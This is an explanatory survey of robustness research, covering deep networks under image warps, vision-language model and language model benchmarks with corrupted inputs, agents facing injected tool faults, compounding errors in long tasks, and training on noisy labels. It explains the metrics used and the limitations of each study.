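Unlike sliding or rotating, which move the whole picture in one way, a smooth warp moves each part slightly differently, as if the picture were printed on an unevenly stretched rubber sheet. Mathematicians call such a warp a diffeomorphism, a smooth and reversible mapping that doesn't tear or fold the image. Small warps rarely change what a picture shows, so researchers had long suspected that good image networks work by learning to ignore them.

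Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested that idea with random warps of controlled size. Let s = (u, v) be a position in the image, with both coordinates running from 0 to 1. The warped image τx takes its brightness at s from a slightly different place in the original:

(τx)(s) = x(s − τ(s))

The displacement τ(s) has a horizontal and a vertical part. Each is a sum of waves with random heights:

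τᵤ(u, v) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv)

The vertical part has the same form with its own random numbers. The sines are zero at the edges, so the image's border stays in place. Each Cᵢⱼ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance T/(i² + j²), which makes fine ripples weaker on average than broad ones. A cutoff c removes every wave with i² + j² above c². The main comparison of networks uses c = 3, which leaves four waves in each direction.

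The number T sets the severity of the deformation. If T is too large, the image folds over itself and the change is no longer a proper warp. If T is too small, pixels move by much less than their own width, and the result depends mostly on how the program interpolates between pixels. Petrini and colleagues therefore chose T so that the typical displacement was one pixel.

Their measure, the relative stability index, compares the effect of a warp with the effect of noise:

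R = E|f(τx) − f(x)|² / E|f(x + η) − f(x)|²

Here f(x) is the network's full list of output scores, and E is an average over test images and over random warps or noise. The noise η changes the pixels by as much in total as a typical warp does, but in a random direction. If R is 1, the network reacts as strongly to a warp as to equally large noise. Because the formula squares the distances, an R of 0.01 means the output typically moves a tenth as far under the warp as under the noise. Petrini and colleagues mostly used medians instead of averages, and both led to the same conclusions.

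Before training, R was close to 1 for every architecture and dataset tested, so stability to warps is not built into these networks. After training, it had fallen to between about 0.01 and 0.1 in modern networks. Among simpler networks, R rose above 1 in one without any image-specific structure, and in LeNet, a small image network from 1989, it fell only on CIFAR-10, to about 0.6. R began to fall only once the training set had about 1,000 images, and then kept falling as the set grew.

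Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, five times each, and compared R with the error on ordinary test photographs. The correlation (between the logarithms of the two) was 0.97, and the results lay close to the curve

test error ≈ 0.2 × √R

An R of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%, so halving the error corresponds to dividing R by four.

Dividing by sensitivity to noise mattered, since sensitivity to warps alone had a correlation of only 0.62 with test error. The networks with the lowest test error were the most sensitive to noise. Petrini and colleagues suggest that an accurate network has to change its output sharply near the border between two categories, which makes it react more strongly to small changes in general. It differs from a less accurate one in reacting much less to warps than to other changes of the same size. A tester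 who rewarded low sensitivity to everything could therefore favor a poor classifier.

The link was weaker on other datasets, with correlations of 0.94 for photographs of clothing, 0.81 for house numbers, 0.75 for handwritten digits and 0.74 for a reduced version of ImageNet. For house numbers, sensitivity to warps alone had a slightly higher correlation than R, at 0.87. The high CIFAR-10 figure may also be partly due to including very weak networks alongside very good ones, which widens the range of both R and error. The correlation also does not establish that lowering R would lower the error. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet improved both, but the extra data could explain each improvement separately.

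### Pooling is not the cause

A pooling layer replaces each small block of values inside a network, often 2 × 2, with their maximum or average, so a feature that shifts slightly within the block changes the result little or not at all. For many years, this was the usual explanation for why image networks are stable to warps. It became doubtful when many later networks dropped most of their pooling layers and performed as well or better.

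Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, compared otherwise similar networks with and without pooling. (Convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, scan an image with small grids of weights called filters.) They deformed ImageNet photographs by laying a 5 × 5 grid of points over each image, moving each point by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and smoothly interpolating the movement in between. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, they used a 3 × 3 grid and movements of up to 2 pixels.

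They then measured how far the warp moved each layer's output and divided this by the typical distance between the layer's outputs for two unrelated photographs. A value near 0 means that the warp hardly changes the layer's output, and a value near 1 means that it changes the output about as much as substituting an unrelated photograph would. They repeated every setting with five seeds.

Before training, networks with pooling were more stable to image warps than networks without it. After training, both had nearly the same pattern of stability from layer to layer. The networks without pooling had learned to be stable, so pooling is not necessary for stability. The networks with pooling had become more sensitive to warps than they were at the start, so pooling had initially provided more stability than the task required. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with five different ways of shrinking the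 image between layers.

Ruderman and colleagues traced the learned stability largely to smooth filters, in which neighboring weights have similar values. Such a filter partly averages over neighboring pixels, much as pooling does. Three results support this explanation:

- Smoothing the random filters of an untrained network made it more stable to warps.
- Filters became smoother during training on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with or without pooling.
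- In artificial tasks where every category consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit, stronger warps led to smoother filters.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. The different designs then no longer converged and kept clearly different patterns of stability. Since only the labels had changed, the earlier convergence toward a common level of stability came from the relation between photographs and labels. This also limits what a warp test can show about an architecture, because the same architecture can become stable or unstable depending on its task.

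### Vision-language models and the order of severity

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. All have openly available weights and at most about 30 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems were not tested. The main results cover nine models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

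The benchmark has 49 deformations. Forty-two come at low, middle and high severity, and seven, such as mirroring the image or removing its color, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Saxena and colleagues applied each setting to 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and to 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are closer to university exam questions.

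Saxena and colleagues also asked the models every question without its image. This lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy with clean images averaged 36%. The models therefore got about two thirds of their MMMU-Pro score from the text alone, and damaging the images would not be expected to reduce that part, so small losses on MMMU-Pro are weak evidence of good vision. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the accuracy lost to a deformation by the accuracy lost when the image is removed. A result of 100% means that the deformed image is no more useful than no image.

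On MMBench, most settings did little harm, but a few did a lot. Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with clean images and lost less than 2 points on average over the 133 settings. Its worst loss, 29.4 points, came from the strongest "upsample" setting, which resamples the image at a different resolution. This setting was the worst for all nine models, which lost 26 to 34 points. Strong local stretching was second worst, with losses of 23 to 29 points. An average over many deformations can hide such failures, and these matter because ordinary software often resizes images before a model receives them.

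Saxena and colleagues also question whether more severe damage is always harder for a model. They point out that a mild version of one deformation can do more harm than a strong version of another. Low-severity glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL families' scores by less than 1 point. This is not very surprising, since severity levels are not comparable across deformations.

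The other point is more troubling for anyone who relies on severity levels. Glass blur became less harmful as its severity increased:

| Accuracy lost on MMBench, in points | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur, Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Glass blur, InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Local stretching, Qwen3-VL | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Local stretching, InternVL3.5 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |

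A tester who tried only the strongest glass blur and assumed that weaker blur was safer would underestimate the risk. This may be partly due to how the blur levels are defined, because a level that looks more severe to people does not necessarily remove more of the information that a model uses. Local stretching behaved as expected, so the problem does not affect every deformation.

### Weakness on spatial changes

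Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect this is because most of these models process an image by cutting it into small square patches. Stretching or resampling disturbs the contents of each patch, whereas a change in brightness leaves the arrangement intact. They did not test this explanation, and some models also perform worse when nothing in the image moves. Strong shot noise lowered scores by 12.4 points for the InternVL models and 12.9 for the Gemma model, compared with 5.1 for the Qwen models.

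Turning the images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, mirroring them by 6.9, and inverting their colors by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues count all of this as model failure, but they kept the questions and expected answers fixed. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about what is on the left, and inverting its colors changes the correct answer to a question about the color of a car. Some of the losses are therefore probably due to changed answers rather than model failure. Resampling and mild glass blur do not have this problem, so they are stronger evidence of spatial weakness.

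Larger models were not consistently more robust. The smallest and the largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 5 of the 133 settings, while the 4-billion-weight InternVL model did so in 13. Reasoning before answering did not make up for poor images either. The 8-billion-weight Qwen model that reasons first scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly, but its worst loss was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0. As with ResNet-50 and AlexNet, the model with the higher clean accuracy lost more of it.

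Saxena and colleagues also calculate an mCE with the ImageNet-C formula. The best model on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B, scores 62.9%. This can't be compared with the 62.2% that ResNeXt-101 scored in 2019, because the newer score divides by the errors of Gemma 3 instead of AlexNet's and uses different images, tasks and severities. Two mCEs are comparable only if all of these match.

### What accuracy hides

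In a few settings, models were slightly more accurate on damaged images than on clean ones. The gains in VLM-RobustBench were below half a percentage point, or fewer than three answers on a set of 532 questions, and Saxena and colleagues caution that they may be noise.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, studied the causes of such changes. They built a test called BENCH-C from 4,000 multiple-choice questions in six existing collections. Many of these questions are of little use for measuring robustness because the models' answers never change. The researchers therefore ran three small models on every question under 19 deformations at five severities and measured how much the answers varied between severities. They kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models' answers varied, then selected 849 that combined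 strong variation with diverse content. The final test has 849 × 19 × 5 = 80,655 damaged image-question pairs. Because of this selection, failure rates on BENCH-C are higher than should be expected on ordinary questions.

Sui and colleagues tested 13 models and recorded the probability that each one gave to every answer option. They use two quantities. The first, S, is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread. The second, C, is the gap between the model's confidence and its correctness. If the chosen answer is right, C is 1 minus the probability of that answer. If it is wrong, C is the probability itself. A low C is good in both cases. Write ΔS and ΔC for the changes when a damaged image replaces the clean one, and [z]₊ for z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The Robustness Alignment Score is then

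RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The first term rewards a better match between confidence and correctness. The second adds a further penalty when the match gets worse while the model's confidence rises. The third reduces the reward for a better match if the model's confidence has fallen.

Two invented cases with four options show what this adds to accuracy. In the first, a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on the clean image and 40% on the damaged one, where it is still the top choice. Accuracy does not change, but C rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the RAS is −0.5. In the second, a model is wrong on both images, and the probability of its wrong answer rises from 40% to 90%. Accuracy stays the same and C again rises by 0.5, but the model is also more certain on the damaged image, so the RAS is lower, at about −0.8.

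The third term is debatable. A model that was confidently wrong and becomes unsure when the image is damaged loses some credit, even though it has arguably behaved well.

This table divides all the results by whether the answer was right before and after the damage.

| Clean image | Damaged image | Share of cases | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
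| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

On average, 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points while nearly 17% of answers switched. A model can therefore look fairly stable because new errors and corrections partly cancel out. Some corrections are expected by chance, since a model that can no longer detect the relevant detail and guesses among four options will sometimes get a question right that it previously got wrong.

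Sui and colleagues report that mild damage can raise accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable, but they do not give the size of the accuracy gains. Averaged over all the deformations, each of the 13 models lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy. On questions that a model had answered correctly with the clean image, results worsened steadily as the damage became more severe. On questions it had answered wrongly, the average RAS rose with severity. They interpret this rise as instability rather than real improvement, because the same settings did greater harm to the answers that had been right.

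They also emphasize hidden damage, in which the answer stays right but its probability falls. Their averages suggest that this is a smaller problem than the visible changes. Weighted by their shares, cases where the answer doesn't switch between right and wrong account for only about a fifth of the total fall in RAS. Individual answers can still come close to switching without this showing in the average.

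The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate on both clean images (66.7%) and damaged ones (55.2%), but it had the largest loss of accuracy and the worst RAS, −0.118. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy, 4.0 points, but scored only 44.1% on clean images. mPLUG-Owl3 had the best RAS, −0.049, but answered only 41.6% of the questions about damaged images correctly. Qwen2.5-VL would still be the best choice for answering questions about poor images. The RAS is more relevant if another system will use the model's confidence, for example to decide when to pass a question to a person.

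Many commercial models do not provide access to their answer probabilities. A tester can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the answers, and counting how often each option comes up. Sui and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3-VL-Plus with 100 questions and one deformation. The RAS was −0.036 using the estimated probabilities and −0.037 using the model's actual probabilities.

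## Language models and agents on deformed inputs

Changing one character in a text can change the correct answer, whereas a small change to an image usually leaves its label intact. A typing error that turns 15 into 75 changes the answer to a mathematics problem, and deleting three letters from "cannot" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Testers therefore have to control which parts of a text receive errors. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) sets a probability of typing errors and allows them only in the natural-language part of each question. In programming tasks, that part is the written description inside the code, because an error in the code itself could make the task impossible.

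Text also lacks a natural scale of severity. The share of altered words is easy to control, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Writing "there" for "their" alters one word, as does writing "can" for "cannot", and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates text deformations, offers a rough scale for paraphrases by translating a sentence into another language and back. A more distant language changes the wording more. As with images, severity levels still aren't comparable across types of deformation.

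The table applies the usual deformations to an invented question.

| Deformation | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pens cost 3 dollars each. What do 4 pens cost? (A) 7 (B) 12 | B |
| Typing errors | Pens csot 3 dollars each. Waht do 4 pens cost? (A) 7 (B) 12 | B |
| Paraphrase | At 3 dollars apiece, how much would you pay for 4 pens? (A) 7 (B) 12 | B |
| Reordered options | Pens cost 3 dollars each. What do 4 pens cost? (A) 12 (B) 7 | A |
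| Irrelevant sentence | The question also mentions that the shop opened 9 years ago. | B |
| Changed numbers | Pens cost 13 dollars each. What do 14 pens cost? | 182 |
| Damaged or contradictory documents | The model has to look up the price, and two price lists disagree. | Depends on which list is valid |

Reordering the options or changing the numbers alters the correct answer, so the tester has to update the answer key. If documents contradict each other, a question about them has a single correct answer only when something, such as a date, shows which one to trust. Otherwise the best response is to point out the conflict, but a test with one fixed answer would count that as an error.

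### Typing errors and paraphrases on recent models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) deformed the questions of widely used benchmarks. To check that the questions were still answerable, they had a language model judge samples of every deformation and had experts judge the riskiest ones. The questions kept all their crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks in subjects such as science, logic and mathematics, where the models had to reply with the letter of an option.

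This table shows how much accuracy four of the eight models lost under the most harmful deformation in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Points lost | Typing errors and other word damage | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
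| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray spaces, line breaks or quotation marks lowered the score of the smallest of these models by more than 20 points but hardly affected the two commercial models. Damaged words lowered all four models' scores by between 6 and 10 points. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. However, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases and may have made the wording more standard and therefore easier. The losses are somewhat exaggerated, because the largest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

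The GPT-5 figures do not show how the model performs with its full reasoning. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on three harmful kinds of word damage, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning made the answers more accurate, but the damage still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without reasoning.

Models that reason step by step can also lose much more accuracy than this. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy on clean problems from 42% to 90%, but typing errors at a severity of 0.1 lowered it to 70%. The two experiments used different models, tasks and severities, so GPT-4o's age alone can't explain the gap between their results.

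### Changed mathematics problems

In 2024 studies using benchmarks built on GSM8K, reordering the facts in a problem lowered accuracy by over 30%, and adding a single clause lowered it by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested newer models on 100 of the same problems. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still lost much of its accuracy when the problem contained irrelevant context. The stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording.

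Some of the original evidence was weaker than it looked. GSM-Symbolic, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper tested 25 models, found consistently lower accuracy on the 5,000 new versions, and concluded that the models' logical reasoning was limited. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models, all with open weights.

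They objected that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a model can't handle one template, it may fail on all 50 versions. They therefore fitted a statistical model in which each template has its own difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + u

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u is the template's difficulty effect. A negative β₁ means new versions are harder across templates in general. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. For 5 of those 8, it was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

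Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each problem, so 15 and 230 give 1.18 + 2.36 = 3.54. When they controlled for this total, the result was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. Some models had apparently struggled with larger numbers rather than with unfamiliar problems. A non-significant result does not rule out a loss, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small one reliably.

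### Damage or ordinary variation

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so its answer to the same question can change from one run to the next. Testers can turn this randomness off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute it to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

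Accuracy can vary by chance from run to run, so both the clean and the deformed test need repeating. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five random seeds. For each seed, the model answers the same questions in clean and deformed form, and the tester subtracts the deformed accuracy from the clean accuracy. The spread of the five differences shows how far chance could explain the average loss.

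Within a single seed, McNemar's test uses only the questions where the result changed. Suppose that 12 of 100 answers change from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 8 points. If the deformation had no effect, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. If only 8 answers changed, all from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by the same 8 points, but chance would produce such a one-sided split less than 1% of the time.

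Free-form answers need another method, because two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) samples many answers to the original prompt and to the changed one. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than sampling alone would explain.

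Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, which affects their measure of brittleness:

Brittleness = variance between versions of the same question / total variance

This share was about half for most of the openly available models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because they include ordinary variation between runs. Like other robustness scores, brittleness can favor a poor model. A model that always fails on the same half of the questions has a brittleness of zero, while one that answers every question correctly in 95% of its versions has a brittleness of 100%.

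### Faults in an agent's tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, which are programs that search, send messages or change records. Testers can place another program between the agent and its tools to replace some of the tools' replies. A tool may then appear to time out or be missing, or its reply may lack a field or contain an outdated or wrong value.

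In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, trading and file management. The models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each of the 1,920 runs had at most one fault, after which the tools worked normally. A language model judged whether the agent's next message treated the tool's reply as a problem, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the cases that both judged.

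| Fault | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Same final state as a separate clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a timeout, the rate was about 4 points lower, which is within ordinary variation, but a tester who expected clean runs to match 100% of the time would blame the timeout for a loss of 40 points. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

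The third column covers only the state of the simulated files, bookings and accounts, so wrong values look harmless there. If an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, no record changes, but the user still receives false information. Agents missed the problem in 41% of the runs with wrong values. An instruction to check every result did not help the two Claude models that received it. The reasoning models treated faulty replies as a problem 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups' recovery rates did not clearly differ.

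Retrying also works better for explicit errors than for wrong information. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, and each agent passed between 77 and 105 of them. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. With outdated data, the same agent succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whatever the remedy. A retry can't help if the tool returns the same outdated value again.

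Whether an agent could have discovered a wrong value depends on what it sees later. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool reply may contradict the false value before the agent acts on it, only afterwards, or never. Two failed runs with the same fault can therefore be very different evidence about the agent.

The strongest models may already handle the easier faults. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors into tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. Revised recovery instructions improved GPT-4o mini's results, but the Sol and Claude models already completed the recoverable tasks.

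### How often faults occur and how long they last

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with faults based on problems that users and developers reported. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects and matched the mix of faults to the reported failures. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies, and the rest were delays or missing replies.

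They then ran 25 tasks with two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion weights, in three agent frameworks. With faults, the share of runs that finished without crashing or running out of time fell from 95–100% to 88–97%, depending on the model and framework. The average score for completing the task, as judged by another language model, fell much further, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its clean score as the smaller one.

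The test was severe because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent and would recur on every matching call. This made some tasks impossible for any agent to complete properly, so part of the loss reflects the missing tool rather than poor handling of the fault. Public bug reports probably also overrepresent permanent faults, since people are less likely to report a problem that goes away by itself.

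Rabanser and colleagues found much smaller effects. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. With a nominal fault rate of 20%, most models performed nearly as well as without faults. However, the published pseudocode retries a faulty call up to three times before returning an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that end in a fault is therefore

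0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would meet at least one fault in about 19% of tasks, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. The good results are weak evidence that these agents can cope with unreliable tools.

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), tools failed with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. The Claude model still completed 40–45% of tasks at the highest rate, while the Llama model fell from 20% to 8%. The Qwen model stayed at 18–20%.

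Testers can also deform the user's instructions. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) includes vague requests, contradictory requests and changes of topic. A vague request may have several acceptable outcomes, so asking for clarification can be better than acting. Rewording a request avoids this ambiguity if the new version keeps every detail. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task five times, using the abbreviations, sentence fragments and small typing errors typical of real users. Many models did worse on the reworded tasks, and the newest models generally improved only modestly.

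The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because chance can push the score below 1 but not above it, even a model unaffected by rewording will score slightly below 1 on average.

### How errors accumulate

Small losses per step become large ones in long tasks. If a task has N necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

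P(the whole task succeeds) = pᴺ

If each step succeeds with probability p, a 20-step task succeeds 81.8% of the time at p = 0.99 and 54.4% at p = 0.97. A deformation that lowers p from 0.99 to 0.97 would therefore lower the task's success rate by about 27 points.

The formula can also be solved for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

N = log s / log p

For s = 0.5, this gives about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes that small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible. It also finds that real models do not keep the same accuracy from step to step.

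Steps are not independent either. If every step succeeds in half of all tasks, and each step succeeds 98% of the time in the other half, the average success rate per step is still 99%. But about 57% of tasks would get through 100 steps without a failure, compared with 37% under the simple formula.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the reasoning of 13 models and let them continue. A wrong calculation reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. Unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by at most about 6%, even in the smallest models.

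An agent that corrects a mistake can still complete the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and failed for good. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

With invented values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.1, 54% of runs are still clean after 20 steps if the agent never recovers (r = 0), as the simple formula predicts. The share rises to 70% if r is 0.1 and to 87% if r is 0.5, although the error rate per step is the same in all three cases. An agent that often makes mistakes but catches them can therefore outperform one that makes fewer and leaves them in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from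 their first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

Developers can also design tasks to keep errors from building up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided its task into the smallest possible steps and used each model call for only one. Under the simple formula, even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps without an error would require an error rate per step below about one in 1.4 million.

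## Wrong labels and damaged inputs throughout training

In an early experiment on wrong training labels, described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training photograph a random label and trained ordinary image networks on them. One network with 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce all the random labels. On new photographs it was right 9.8% of the time, no better than guessing among ten categories, whereas the same network trained on the true labels reached 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

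These networks had memorized their training sets. The results fit poorly with two explanations that researchers often gave at the time for why networks succeed on new data: the networks' design, and precautions during training that discourage memorizing. The design was the same for true and random labels, and the precautions made only a modest difference. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised accuracy with true labels from 85.8% to 89.1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that deep networks can still generalize, but their capacity alone does not explain why. Researchers still discuss why a perfect fit to the training data so often does no harm, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

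Networks looked far more resilient in the second experiment. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labeled examples and added randomly labeled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still identified 91% of clean MNIST test digits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

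### Why the two results are compatible

Zhang and colleagues' random labels had no connection with the photographs, so a network could lower its training error only by memorizing. Rolnick and colleagues left a weak connection. Out of every 101 labels for a digit, one was correct by design and the other 100 were drawn at random from ten categories, so about ten of those were also correct and about ten fell in each wrong category. The correct label therefore led each wrong one by about 11 to 10, and this small lead was the same across thousands of images.

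In most of these runs, the same image appeared many times with contradictory labels, so no network could have memorized them all. A network could do best by favoring the most common label. Using different images for the random labels gave almost identical results, so the repetition was not essential. The number of correct labels mattered more. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

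A network can also memorize and learn at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks reproduced every training label at every noise level, while their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes a similar case with 5,600 correctly labeled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 with random labels. At the two larger network sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorized every random label. Stopping training early enough to prevent this would have made them slightly worse.

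A short calculation shows why random errors leave something to learn. Suppose there are two categories and noise flips each label with probability η. A model with true error rate E disagrees with the noisy labels when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped:

Disagreement = E(1 − η) + (1 − E)η = η + (1 − 2η)E

With η = 20%, a model that is wrong 5% of the time fails to match 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time fails to match 26%. Diochnos explains that random label noise preserves the expected order of models in this way, so choosing the model that best fits the noisy labels remains a sound method. But the noise shrinks the gap between these two models from 5 percentage points to 3, so detecting it takes more examples, and at η = 50% the gap disappears.

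### The same noise in three kinds of model

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, applied the same rates of random error to a language model, image classifiers and image generators, all trained from scratch. For every 100 correct answers in training they added up to 100 wrong ones. If r is the ratio of wrong to correct answers, the effective error rate is

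e = r / (1 + r)

so r = 1 means that half of the answers are wrong. They also trained (1 + r) times as long, to keep the number of correct answers constant. Any loss should then come from the wrong answers rather than from a shortage of correct ones.

The image generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture of a requested category. To score them, Peng and Jin requested pictures of random categories and used a separate classifier to label each picture. The last two columns of this table give the share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the requested category.

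| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | ImageNet-1000 classifier | CIFAR-10 generator | CIFAR-100 generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 79.0% | 73.8% | 94.1% | 65.2% |
| 9.1% | 95.1% | 77.3% | 73.5% | 84.2% | 54.3% |
| 23.1% | 90.2% | 67.7% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| 33.3% | 89.2% | 63.7% | 73.7% | 57.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 61.7% | 74.8% | 40.6% | 17.0% |

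The language model was the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 (2019), trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text to predict each token from the ones before it. Peng and Jin replaced some of the target tokens with random ones but left the input text intact, so only the labels were wrong. When half of the targets were random, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the typical probability fell from about 5.7% to 2.8%.

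Peng and Jin conclude that language models and large classifiers are highly robust, small classifiers moderately so, and diffusion models fragile. The diffusion models' pictures increasingly showed the wrong thing, but they still looked much like photographs. A standard measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 3.49 to 3.62, and more on CIFAR-100, from 5.38 to 6.28.

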